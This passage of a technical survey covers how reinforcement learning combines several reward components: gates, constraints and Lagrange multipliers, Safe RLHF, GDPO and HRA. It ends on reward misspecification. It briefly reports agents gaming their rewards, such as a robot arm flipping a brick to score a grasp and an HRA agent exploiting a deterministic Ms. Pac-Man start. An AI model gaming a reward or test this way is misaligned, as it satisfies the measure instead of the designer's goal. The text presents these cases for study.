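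Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model maximising whichever reward is easier, almost regardless of the weights. Within about 100 steps, a smaller model they trained learned to keep its answers short, while its accuracy fell. GRPO probably contributes by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. When all 16 answers in a group are wrong, their ungated rewards are either w or 0. The division cancels w, so the model learns to be brief just as strongly when w is 0.25 as when it is 1.0. The gate prevents this by giving all these answers a reward of 0.

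With the gate, the model's answers were more accurate but longer than without it, and with GRPO at full weight accuracy was still two points below the untrained model's. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than three points and the smaller differences mean little. But the average over five benchmarks shows a similar pattern. The untrained model scored 68.0%, the ungated versions between 67.8% and 69.3%, and the gated ones between 68.3% and 71.2%.

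A gate works poorly when the model is almost never correct, because the model then almost never earns the gated reward, r₂. And if r₁ comes from an imprecise judge instead of an answer key, a small error near the threshold can give the model all of r₂ or none of it.

### Strict priority

A designer may feel that no gain in speed can make up for a collision. A strict priority order expresses this. If J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average returns on the two components, one policy beats another when

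$$J_1 > J_1', \quad \text{or} \quad J_1 = J_1' \text{ and } J_2 > J_2'.$$

Taken literally, the rule is usually too strict. A car that stays parked has the fewest collisions, so it ranks above every car that drives. Exact ties between average returns are also rare, and without a tie the lower-priority component has no effect.

On a single trip, a large enough weight can have the same effect as strict priority. If collisions come in whole numbers and the reward for speed lies between 0 and 10, a penalty of 11 per collision ensures that a trip with fewer collisions always scores higher. But average collision rates can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so no finite penalty ensures the same when comparing policies by their averages. A practical version of strict priority turns it into a constraint by maximising J₂ among the policies whose J₁ is within some margin of the best.

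### Constraints and changing weights

With a constraint, the designer sets a limit d instead of a weight, and the agent maximises its average return J_R while keeping an average cost J_C at or below d. A limit such as "at most 1% of drives may leave the road" is easier to discuss with a regulator than a weight of 0.8.

The usual method gives the cost a weight λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, and adjusts it during training. The agent maximises J_R − λJ_C, and after each update

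$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\bigr),$$

where η sets the size of the adjustment. If the cost is over the limit, λ rises and the penalty gets heavier. If it is under the limit, λ falls, and the agent can concentrate on the reward.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut across a lawn. The shortcut earns a reward of 1, the road earns 0, and the lawn's owner allows the shortcut on at most 30% of trips. The best permitted policy takes it on exactly 30%. No fixed penalty per shortcut can make this the only best policy. If the penalty is below 1, the robot should always take the shortcut, and if it is above 1, it should never take it. At exactly 1, every policy earns the same after the penalty, including always taking the shortcut.

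Adjusting λ brings the share of trips that cross the lawn to 30% only on average. If the robot adapts fully between updates, then with η = 0.5 and λ = 0.9 it always takes the shortcut, and the next update raises λ to 1.25. The robot then stops taking the shortcut, and λ falls by 0.15 at each update until it is below 1, when the robot starts again. Over all of training it crosses the lawn on about 30% of trips, but the policy the designer finally saves may cross it every time.

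### A driving test of the rules

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) compared a product, weighted sums and constraints on the same task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan a car's path. The benchmark's score is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or runs a traffic light. Otherwise the score is a weighted average of progress, comfort and similar measures. The constrained versions maximised this average while limiting each of the first three violations to 1%.

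| Training | Score, real scenes | Stayed in drivable area | Progress | Score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.651 | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.444 |
| Product | 0.612 | 80.0% | 0.944 | 0.381 |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.445 | 62.5% | 0.968 | 0.347 |
| Sum, 0.8 on drivable area | 0.463 | 64.3% | 0.967 | 0.350 |
| Same sum, separate normalisation | 0.623 | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.385 |
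| Constraints | 0.743 | 88.7% | 0.868 | 0.436 |
| Constraints, separate normalisation | 0.774 | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.516 |

With equal weights, the car left the drivable area more often, but its extra progress offset the penalty. Raising the weight on the drivable area to 0.8 and cutting the weight on progress and comfort to 0.05 made almost no difference until Girgis and colleagues also normalised each component separately.

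Training on the product lowered the score, even though the score was that same product. A drive that breaks one rule earns the same zero as a drive that breaks three, so the model gets no reward for fixing one fault while others remain. Training on the product with PPO, an older algorithm, also brought the score below its starting value, so GRPO was not the only cause.

The constraints worked best, but they were not fully met. On these difficult test scenes, the best GRPO version stayed in the drivable area 92.8% of the time, short of the 99% target. A constrained version of PPO did slightly better on the synthetic scenes, scoring 0.536, and a planner with hand-written rules and privileged information beat every trained model.

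### Several reward models for one language model

Constraints are attractive for language models because learned reward models are reliable only up to a point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward component measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and another measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They judged the replies by an average of other text-quality measures, in place of human ratings.

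As either component rose, quality first improved and then declined. Moskovitz and colleagues call the turning point a *proxy point*. Because the components were correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two proxy points found separately, so a designer can't find the limits by testing one component at a time.

Their most successful method kept the model as close as possible to its original behaviour while holding each component at its proxy point, rather than maximising the components. The multipliers could become negative, so a component that overshot its target began to count against the model. This method gave better replies than a weighted sum, even though the researchers tuned the weighted sum with ten runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. It also stayed more stable when they trained for three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too high or too low made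 the results worse.

The method needs some access to the true reward, because the designer has to find out where quality starts to fall. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the resources needed by searching for the targets during a single run, but they had only two components and a small range of sensible targets. The multipliers can also react too slowly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method, found that the multipliers stayed high for too long after the model had met its constraints, and replaced the function that bounded them with a simple cut-off.

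Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used a constraint to balance helpfulness against harm. When a model is asked how to become a serial killer, it can give a detailed answer or refuse, and a rater who must pick the better response has to weigh the two aims implicitly. Dai and colleagues had raters judge helpfulness and safety separately, and agreement between raters rose from 62% for a single preference to 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety. They trained one network to predict helpfulness and another to predict a cost that is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. They then trained the model to maximise predicted helpfulness while keeping the average predicted cost below a limit.

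Safe RLHF compares its changing multiplier with seven fixed ones, from 0.01 to 100, by training models on helpfulness minus a fixed multiple of the harmfulness score. Low multiples gave too little weight to safety, and high ones gave too little to helpfulness. GPT-4 judged even the models trained with moderate multiples, 1 and 2, to be worse than the one trained with the changing multiplier. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful answers on the paper's test prompts had fallen from 53.1% to 2.5%. People also preferred the final model for helpfulness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original. These gains can't all be attributed to the constraint, because each round also added new human judgments and, from the second round on, new prompts from researchers trying to provoke harmful answers.

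Dai and colleagues first formulated the constraint for every answer, but they could not enforce it that way, so they relaxed it to an average. An average again allows compensation, because harmless answers can offset a dangerous one. Nine harmless answers with a cost of −1 each and one dangerous answer with a cost of 8 have an average cost of −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero.

### Later work on constrained training

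Much of the later work tries to make the limit stronger than a cap on the average cost estimated by the cost model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal assurance that the trained model will meet its constraint, and replaces the average with a requirement that must hold with high confidence. Another method, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). The method proposed in that 2026 paper leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model is writing its answer.

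Other researchers address the robot's swings between extremes. As Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge, the standard guarantee covers the average of all the policies during training, not the last one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) adds that averaging the parameters of a large model isn't useful. It proposes a fixed penalty on the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. In the lawn example, a penalty of 2 gives an objective of p − 2 max(p − 0.3, 0), where p is the share of trips that use the shortcut. This objective is highest at exactly 30%. A fixed penalty works here because it applies to the average rather than to each trip, but that also means it still lets harmless answers offset harmful ones.

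Language models also benefit from the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the robot began by taking the shortcut half the time, and such a penalty had a weight of 0.1, then with a fixed λ of 1.085 the single best policy would be to take the shortcut 30% of the time. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies this kind of training with several weighted aims and constraints, and seeks a guarantee for the final model. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies Girgis and colleagues' approach to robot models that turn images and instructions into movements.

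### Choosing which component to constrain

To use a constraint, the designer must decide which component to maximise and which to constrain. Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness within a limit on harm. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) reports an experiment that did the reverse, maximising a safety score while requiring a minimum level of helpfulness. Both scores rose, and the shortfall in helpfulness fell from 0.24 to almost zero.

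The same choice comes up with short answers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, maximise correctness within a budget of B tokens per answer, on average. Their first version charged each answer in proportion to its length L. Whenever λ was positive, the model gained by shortening answers that were already within the budget, and its answers collapsed to almost nothing. They therefore made the cost zero up to the budget:

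$$c = \max\left(\frac{L - B}{B},\ 0\right).$$

They also capped λ at B/(L_max − B), where L_max is the longest answer the trainer allows. Without the cap, a short wrong answer could outscore a long correct one, the same fault that the gate removed in the earlier experiment. With a budget B of 2,000 tokens and an L_max of 4,000, the cap is 1.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way used 52% fewer tokens on four mathematics benchmarks, and its average accuracy fell only from 51.1% to 50.3%. On AIME 2024, the hardest of the four, accuracy fell from 38.8% to 34.8%. The method's theoretical guarantee is weak at these settings because it allows the clipped cost to lower accuracy by up to B/L_max, or 50 percentage points.

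The alternative is to treat accuracy as the constraint and shorten answers as long as accuracy holds, as in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025). Girgis and colleagues took a similar approach to school mathematics problems, rewarding brevity and setting minimum rates for correctness and format. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved 88.7% of the problems with an average of 257 tokens. GDPO, without constraints, produced answers half as long but solved only 76.8%. When brevity is the main reward, the check on correctness needs to be dependable, because only the constraint keeps the model from giving short, useless answers.

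### Can one number express every goal?

Weighted sums, products and gates all give the agent a single number to maximise. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) built on this idea in *Reward Is Enough*, arguing that pursuing reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities people associate with intelligence. In their view, a single number can represent weighted combinations of aims, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk.

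Vamplew and colleagues (2022) replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* that agents should receive a separate number for each aim. With a single number, someone has to set the trade-off between aims before training, and an agent that has learned only the total can't easily adapt when people's priorities change. They also considered it unsafe to rely on one number to keep a powerful system's behaviour ethical.

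Part of this disagreement is about weighted sums, not single-number rewards in general. A weighted sum can't select (4, 4) over both (10, 0) and (0, 10), but another single reward can. The agent receives the smaller of its two totals at the end of the episode, which is 4 for (4, 4) and 0 for the other two. This reward depends on everything the agent has earned so far. Most theory assumes a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, so the designer has to include the running totals in the state.

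A single Markov reward still cannot express some goals. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2023) considered rules that rank policies by combining their average returns on several components. They proved that a single Markov reward can rank all policies in the same order only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum.

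For example, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10) has average returns of (5, 5). A rule that compares policies by their lower average gives this agent 5 and each pure choice 0. Under any single reward, however, the coin-tosser's expected return is halfway between those of the two pure choices, so it can't exceed both. If the designer wants balance in every episode, (4, 4) is best, and a single reward can express that preference. If only the averages matter, the coin toss is better than (4, 4), which is better than either pure choice, and no single reward can produce that ranking.

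Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a person's preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold. Four of their five conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns time:

| Condition | Meaning | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The person can compare any two prospects | Refusing to weigh safety against speed |
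| Transitivity | Preferences don't run in circles | Following majority votes among passengers, regulators and cyclists |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse their order | Allowing the shortcut on up to 30% of trips |
| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst of three prospects is exactly as good as the middle one | Strict priority for safety |
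| Consistency over time | Putting the same step before two futures only scales the difference between them | Wanting balanced totals, unless the state records them |

The lawn example violates independence because the owner prefers a robot that never takes the shortcut to one that always does, but does not mind if a robot takes it on some trips.

The four works therefore differ more in their assumptions than in their mathematics. Silver and colleagues assume goals that a designer could in principle score one history at a time. Skalse and Abate include goals that refer to averages over many episodes, and they take the components and the state as given. Bowling and colleagues do not say which preferences people ought to have. Vamplew and colleagues' practical objection applies even when all five conditions hold, because proving that a suitable reward exists does not help anyone write it down.

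Constrained training is compatible with these results because it does not use one fixed reward. The agent maximises a single number at each update, but the multiplier keeps changing how that number depends on the components.

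## Keeping reward components apart during learning

Designers usually add the reward components together before learning starts, so the learning algorithm receives only the total. A total of 1 may come from a correct answer in the wrong format or a wrong answer in the right format, and the algorithm treats the two alike.

The sum can also come later. An agent that learns values can keep a separate estimate for each component and add the estimates when it chooses an action. GRPO doesn't use value estimates, but the trainer can compute a separate advantage for each component and add them.

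### Separate value estimates

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divide an agent into subagents, each with its own reward function and its own Q-values. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' Q-values for each action and picks the action with the highest total:

$$Q(s, a) = \sum_k Q_k(s, a).$$

The arbitrator could instead collect a recommended action from each subagent, but this would lose information. Suppose one subagent values three routes at 10, 9 and 0, and another values them at 0, 9 and 10. They would recommend the first and third routes, each worth 10 in total. Neither would recommend the middle route, which is worth 18.

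*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) used the same sum to make values easier to learn. Its method, HRA, trains one network with a separate output for each reward component. All of these outputs help choose the agent's actions, unlike the outputs for auxiliary tasks in UNREAL.

In the first test of Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), an agent collected five fruits from ten possible locations in a 10-by-10 grid. The total value depends on the agent's position and which fruits remain, which gives about 64,000 combinations, while the value of one fruit depends only on the agent's position and whether that fruit is still there, which gives 200 combinations. HRA learned much faster than an agent that trained the same network on the total reward.

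### Ms. Pac-Man

In the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding four ghosts. Van Seijen and colleagues gave every pellet, fruit and ghost its own reward component. They used the game's points as rewards and added a penalty of 1,000 for touching a ghost.

The agent learned a separate value function for reaching each location in the game's four mazes, nearly 1,800 in total. To value a pellet, it multiplied the function for the pellet's location by the pellet's reward. The full game has about 10^77 states, but each function covers only about 1,000, few enough to store in a table.

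When all the values were simply added together, the agent's score reached about 10,000 points and then fell. Once only a few pellets remained, their combined value was too small to outweigh the ghosts, so the agent avoided ghosts instead of finishing the level. The problem grew as the agent learned more about the ghosts. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed it by adding up the values for everything that earns points, rescaling that total to between 0 and 1, and cutting the ghost multiplier from −1,000 to −10. Separate estimates therefore still need sensible weights, and a weight that works early in a level can be wrong once few pellets remain.

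These are the final scores, from the game's usual start and from random points in games that people had played:

| Player | Usual start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C, given object positions | 2,423 | 589 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |

A3C, a standard algorithm that learns from the total reward, scored 2,168 from the usual start with ordinary screen images, so knowing where the objects were helped it very little. HRA also trained on fewer frames, about 150 million compared with 800 million for A3C. But HRA had more built-in knowledge of the game and special exploration bonuses, so its advantage over A3C can't be attributed to splitting the reward alone.

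Another version of HRA recorded any sequence of moves that completed a level without losing a life, and repeated it whenever the same level came up. It reached 999,990 points, the highest score the game can display. This worked because the game plays out identically from its usual start. Van Seijen and colleagues present the method as exploiting a weak test.

### Why the totals can be wrong

The value of an action depends on what the agent does next. HRA's basic update uses the next action that is best for each component separately:

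$$Q_k(s, a) \leftarrow r_k + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s', a').$$

But the agent can take only one next action. Suppose a robot with one parcel stands at a junction. It can deliver the parcel to the north office, for a reward of 1 on the first component, or to the south office, for a reward of 1 on the second. Either delivery ends the episode. The robot can also wait. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Action | North component | South component | Total |
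|---|---|---|---|
| Drive north | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Drive south | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait (separate next actions) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Wait (shared next action: north) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

When each reward component's value is computed with its own next action, the value of waiting includes a delivery to each office, although the robot has only one parcel. Waiting therefore looks better than driving at every step, so the robot waits forever and gets no reward.

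*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, gives an example from a small grid, where an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure worth 15 and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, but the agent's value for hitting the wall included both the treasure and some gold elsewhere. In a second task, landing a simulated rocket, HRA's policy kept getting worse during training.

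The remedy is to choose the next action once, using the total, and put it into every component's update:

$$a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_k Q_k(s', a'), \qquad Q_k(s, a) \leftarrow r_k + \gamma\, Q_k(s', a^{+}).$$

At the junction, this lowers the value of waiting to 0.9, so the robot makes a delivery. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that if the agent stores its values in a table, then under the usual conditions for Q-learning it converges to the best policy and to the correct value of each component under that policy. The standard proof covers only the total, and the components are harder because the shared action can change during learning. They showed that the component updates nevertheless become well behaved after a finite number of steps.

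Russell and Zimdars had found another solution, which is for every subagent to use Sarsa, an algorithm that updates each value from the action the agent actually takes next. The whole agent then learns the best policy, which it doesn't do if each subagent uses ordinary Q-learning. But Sarsa's values reflect the random actions an agent takes to explore during training, so they don't exactly describe an agent that has stopped exploring.

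HRA's high scores in *Ms. Pac-Man* are consistent with this, because its designers used a different update there. Each function estimated how well the agent would do if it moved at random from then on. The values can be added because they all assume the same random behaviour. At the junction, random next actions give waiting a total value of 0.86, and the robot again makes a delivery. Choosing the action with the highest total value doesn't always give the best policy, but van Seijen and colleagues found that it worked well in many navigation tasks. In the fruit task, it worked better than HRA's basic update.

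### Explaining a decision

Correct component values can also show why an agent prefers one action to another. Suppose a car brakes instead of overtaking, and its estimates differ as follows:

| Component | Value of braking minus value of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Safety | +5 |
| Traffic law | +4 |
| Comfort | +1 |
| Fuel | −1 |
| Progress | −6 |

Braking scores 3 points higher in total. With 20 components, such a list would be hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a *minimal sufficient explanation*. It starts with the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages add up to 7, and safety and traffic law add up to 9. The explanation then adds the smallest set of disadvantages that makes all of those advantages necessary. Progress is enough, because its 6 points would outweigh safety alone. The car brakes because safety and traffic law together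 matter more than the lost progress.

These numbers are the agent's predictions and can be wrong, which makes them useful for finding faults. Juozapaitis and colleagues worked out why the HRA agent was walking into the wall by looking at its separate values, which included predicted reward for gold it was never going to collect.

### Separate advantages

GRPO compares the total rewards of several answers to the same prompt. GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues used in their experiment with weights and gates, normalises each component within the group first and then adds the results:

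$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \operatorname{mean}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}.$$

It then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that adding more components doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, training occasionally failed to converge.

Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn two yes-or-no rewards. The sample standard deviation, calculated with a divisor of one less than the number of answers, is 0.71 for scores of 0 and 1.

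| Total rewards of the two answers | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |

GRPO gives the better answer the same advantage whether it scores higher on one reward component or both, while GDPO gives it twice as much advantage for both as for one.

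With more answers, GDPO also gives more credit for a reward that few of them earn. Suppose one of four answers is correct but badly formatted, two are wrong but well formatted, and the last is wrong and badly formatted. The first three each have a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives each an advantage of +0.5. GDPO gives the correct answer +0.63 and the two well-formatted ones +0.37 each.

Liu and colleagues also describe a case with three answers, where two earn only the first reward and the other earns only the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero because their total rewards are equal. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but this is true only for each reward separately. The advantages for the two rewards are exact opposites, so they add up to zero when the rewards are weighted equally.

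### How much GDPO helps

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a language model has to choose a program and supply its inputs. The reward for a correct call ranged from −3 to 3, and the reward for the right format was 0 or 1. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which is another way to give a larger advantage for winning on both components. These are averages over five training runs:

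| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The version without division never learned the format. One likely reason is that, without division, a group of answers that differ widely in correctness produces a much larger update than a group that differs only in format.

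In mathematics, with rewards for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens, GDPO's advantage over GRPO varied between models. Averaged over five benchmarks, GDPO scored 3.2 percentage points higher for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only 0.6 points higher for a 7-billion-parameter one and 0.3 for Qwen3-4B. The smallest model's training reward for correctness began to fall after about 400 steps under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO. In programming, with three rewards, models trained with the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but those trained with GDPO wrote programs with fewer bugs and exceeded the length limit less often.

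Later experiments by other teams also had mixed results. In one tool-calling test, GDPO beat GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model but did slightly worse with a 3-billion-parameter one. Separate normalisation clearly helped the weighted sum in Girgis and colleagues' driving experiment.

GDPO can also magnify trivial differences. Suppose four answers score 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 for format, and two of them are correct. After normalisation, the best and worst formats have advantages of +1.16 and −1.16, while correct and wrong answers have +0.87 and −0.87, so a 0.03 difference in format outweighs correctness.

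### Weights that change during training

Several methods from 2026 reduce the influence of components that the model has already learned. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) bases each component's weight on its coefficient of variation, its standard deviation divided by its mean across the training batch. If correctness has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.09, its coefficient is 0.1. If format has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, its coefficient is 2, so format gets 20 times the weight of correctness until the model learns the format.

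This describes their tool-calling experiment fairly well. The correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, when the model was only starting to learn the format. With the changing weights, it learned the format sooner. Final accuracy rose only slightly:

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.6% | 36.3% |
| GRPO with SAW | 33.5% | 36.4% |
| GDPO | 33.8% | 35.6% |
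| GDPO with SAW | 34.0% | 36.6% |

SAW added less than 3% to the training time, whereas a method that compared the components' gradients more than doubled it and was no more accurate overall. However, He and colleagues tested SAW with only two components at a time. The weights also depend on where each component's scale starts. A component with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 has a coefficient of variation of 0.5, but adding 10 to every score would reduce that to about 0.02 without changing how the answers rank.

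Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure progress by how close each component's average is to its maximum. If s is 0 at the lowest possible average and 1 at the highest, the new weight is

$$\tilde{w}_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\alpha},$$

where a larger α shifts the weights more strongly. With α = 1 and equal starting weights, a format reward that averages 0.95 out of 1 gets a weight of 0.05, and a correctness reward that averages 0.4 gets 0.6. If the model starts to neglect the format, its average falls and its weight rises again.

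This method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks, but each model was the product of a single training run. Wang and colleagues also compared several methods on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with rewards for correct and short answers and two or three runs per method:

| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
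| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| Saturation weights (α = 0.75) | 49.9% | 856 |

The saturation weights kept answers short without the loss of accuracy that GRPO and GDPO caused. The weights' advantage over GDPO may come partly from allowing longer answers. The comparison with SAW is fairer because its answers were the same length, but the difference of 2.5 points is not much larger than the variation between runs.

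### Credit for the relevant words

GDPO still gives every token of an answer the same advantage. Suppose a model writes a database query that has the right format and runs without errors, but returns the wrong rows because it uses "at least" instead of "more than". The penalty for the wrong result falls equally on the faulty comparison and the correct format tags.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MRTPO, a method that gives each reward component's advantage mainly to the tokens relevant to that component. To identify these tokens, MRTPO uses the information behind each reward, such as the required format, an error message or a reference query. It runs the finished answer through the model once with all this information in the prompt and once with one component's information removed. If removing the reference query greatly changes the model's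 predictions at the comparison sign, for example, that token is highly relevant to the reward for a correct result.

If q_{k,t} is the relevance of token t to component k, and q̄_k is the average over the answer, the token receives the component's advantage multiplied by

$$(1 - \beta) + \beta\, \frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar{q}_k}.$$

Zhai and colleagues set β to 0.5. A token with five times the average relevance then gets three times the usual advantage, and an irrelevant token gets half. The multipliers average 1, so the weighting moves credit between tokens in an answer without changing the total.

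On database queries, MRTPO averaged 68.6% accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter model and 73.2% with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 67.3% and 71.6% for GDPO. Randomly reassigning the multipliers within each answer reduced the larger model's accuracy to 71.0%, which shows that the gain came from finding the right tokens. Using one set of multipliers for all the components together gave 72.6%, so most of the gain didn't require a separate set for each.

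In tool calling, MRTPO's final results were close to GDPO's, but the model learned the format much sooner. After ten training steps, it used the right format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% under GDPO. The gains were larger on a test of instructions with constraint types not seen in training, at 2.4 and 3.2 points over GDPO for two models. On another instruction-following test, one of those models scored lower with MRTPO than with GDPO.

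MRTPO lengthens each training step by 10% to 20%. It also needs a reward that affects particular words and whose basis the designer can write down as text. A length reward has no such basis, so Zhai and colleagues recommend spreading its advantage evenly.

### Correlated rewards

Reward components often overlap. If a format reward with a weight of 0.5 and a length reward with a weight of 0.3 always rise and fall together, they act like a single reward with a weight of 0.8. Gates make this more likely, because every gated reward drops to zero whenever the main reward is too low.

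Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, tried to remove the overlap. Their method, WAS-PO, normalises the components across the batch, then decorrelates them while keeping each as close as possible to the original. It applies the designer's weights to the transformed components.

Whether this is a correction depends on what the designer meant by the weights. A designer who wants each point of format reward to count for half a point of correctness reward doesn't need to adjust for correlation. Olaleye and colleagues point out that adding the rewards before normalising them, as GRPO does, preserves this ratio. GDPO changes the ratio because it divides each component's weight by that component's standard deviation on each prompt.

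Removing correlation can even reverse a reward. With two components weighted a and b, where a is larger, the smaller weight becomes negative once their correlation exceeds

$$\frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2}.$$

For weights of 1.0 and 0.3, the second component's weight turns negative when the correlation exceeds 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights on the normalised components become 2.94 and −2.01, so the model is rewarded for lowering the second component.

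Olaleye and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model on school mathematics. They gave the format reward only for correct answers, so it was nearly identical to the correctness reward at first. The share of answers earning the format reward fell from 67% to 13%, while accuracy continued to rise. A correct answer without the required format now had the largest advantage, and the model learned to write such answers.

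In tool calling, the results depended on the number of components:

| Components | Training reward, GDPO | Training reward, WAS-PO | Test accuracy, GDPO | Test accuracy, WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| 3 | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

With three or four components, WAS-PO earned more training reward than GDPO in all ten pairs of runs, but the extra reward didn't improve accuracy on new prompts. The differences in test accuracy with two and three components were not statistically significant, and the figures for four come from only two runs of each method. Plain GRPO matched or exceeded GDPO's test accuracy with two and four components. Olaleye and colleagues don't recommend their method for improving test accuracy. They suggest merging rewards that measure nearly the same thing, which avoids counting them twice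 without the risk of reversing one.

### Faulty components

Separate values and advantages help an agent learn from its reward components, but they don't correct a component that measures the wrong thing. Popov and colleagues' robot arm earned its grasping reward by flipping a brick over. A separate value for grasping would have correctly predicted that reward. The designers could have used it to see where the agent's return came from, but not to detect that the brick was upside down.

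More efficient learning can make such faults worse, and Zhai and colleagues warn that their method also makes misspecified rewards easier to optimise. Scores may rise despite the problem if the same faulty measure supplies both the reward and the test. When He and colleagues trained a model to summarise online posts, SAW raised GDPO's score from 18.8 to 19.1 out of 20, but the language model that gave the scores had also supplied the rewards, so the result doesn't show whether readers would prefer the summaries.

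Adjusting the weights during training can favour a faulty component. Suppose a format check wrongly rejects half of all well-formatted answers at random. The average format reward then can't rise above 0.5, however well the model follows the format. With α = 1, the saturation rule keeps the format weight at 0.5 or more, while a correctness reward that averages 0.9 gets a weight of only 0.1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a reward's distance from its maximum doesn't necessarily reflect how much it can improve, and their tests with corrupted length rewards showed that the method is sensitive to such noise.

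## How a reward with several parts goes wrong

When an agent misbehaves, its designer has to work out what is wrong with the reward before changing it. Raising the weight on Popov and colleagues' grasping reward would only have rewarded the robot arm more for flipping the brick over, because the fault was in how the program measured the brick's height. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) divided such faults into three types and trained agents on nine deliberately faulty rewards to see which did harm.

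### Three types of misspecification

Pan and colleagues illustrate the types with a city that wants short commutes and, to limit carbon emissions, little acceleration.

- *Misweighting:* The proxy reward measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. If the penalty for acceleration is too small, cars arrive quickly but emit too much carbon.
- *Wrong measure:* The proxy measures the right concept in the wrong way, which Pan and colleagues call an ontological misspecification. The city might measure congestion by average speed instead of average commute time.
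- *Narrow scope:* The proxy covers only some places or times. If the city monitors speed only on highways, it may push the congestion onto local streets.

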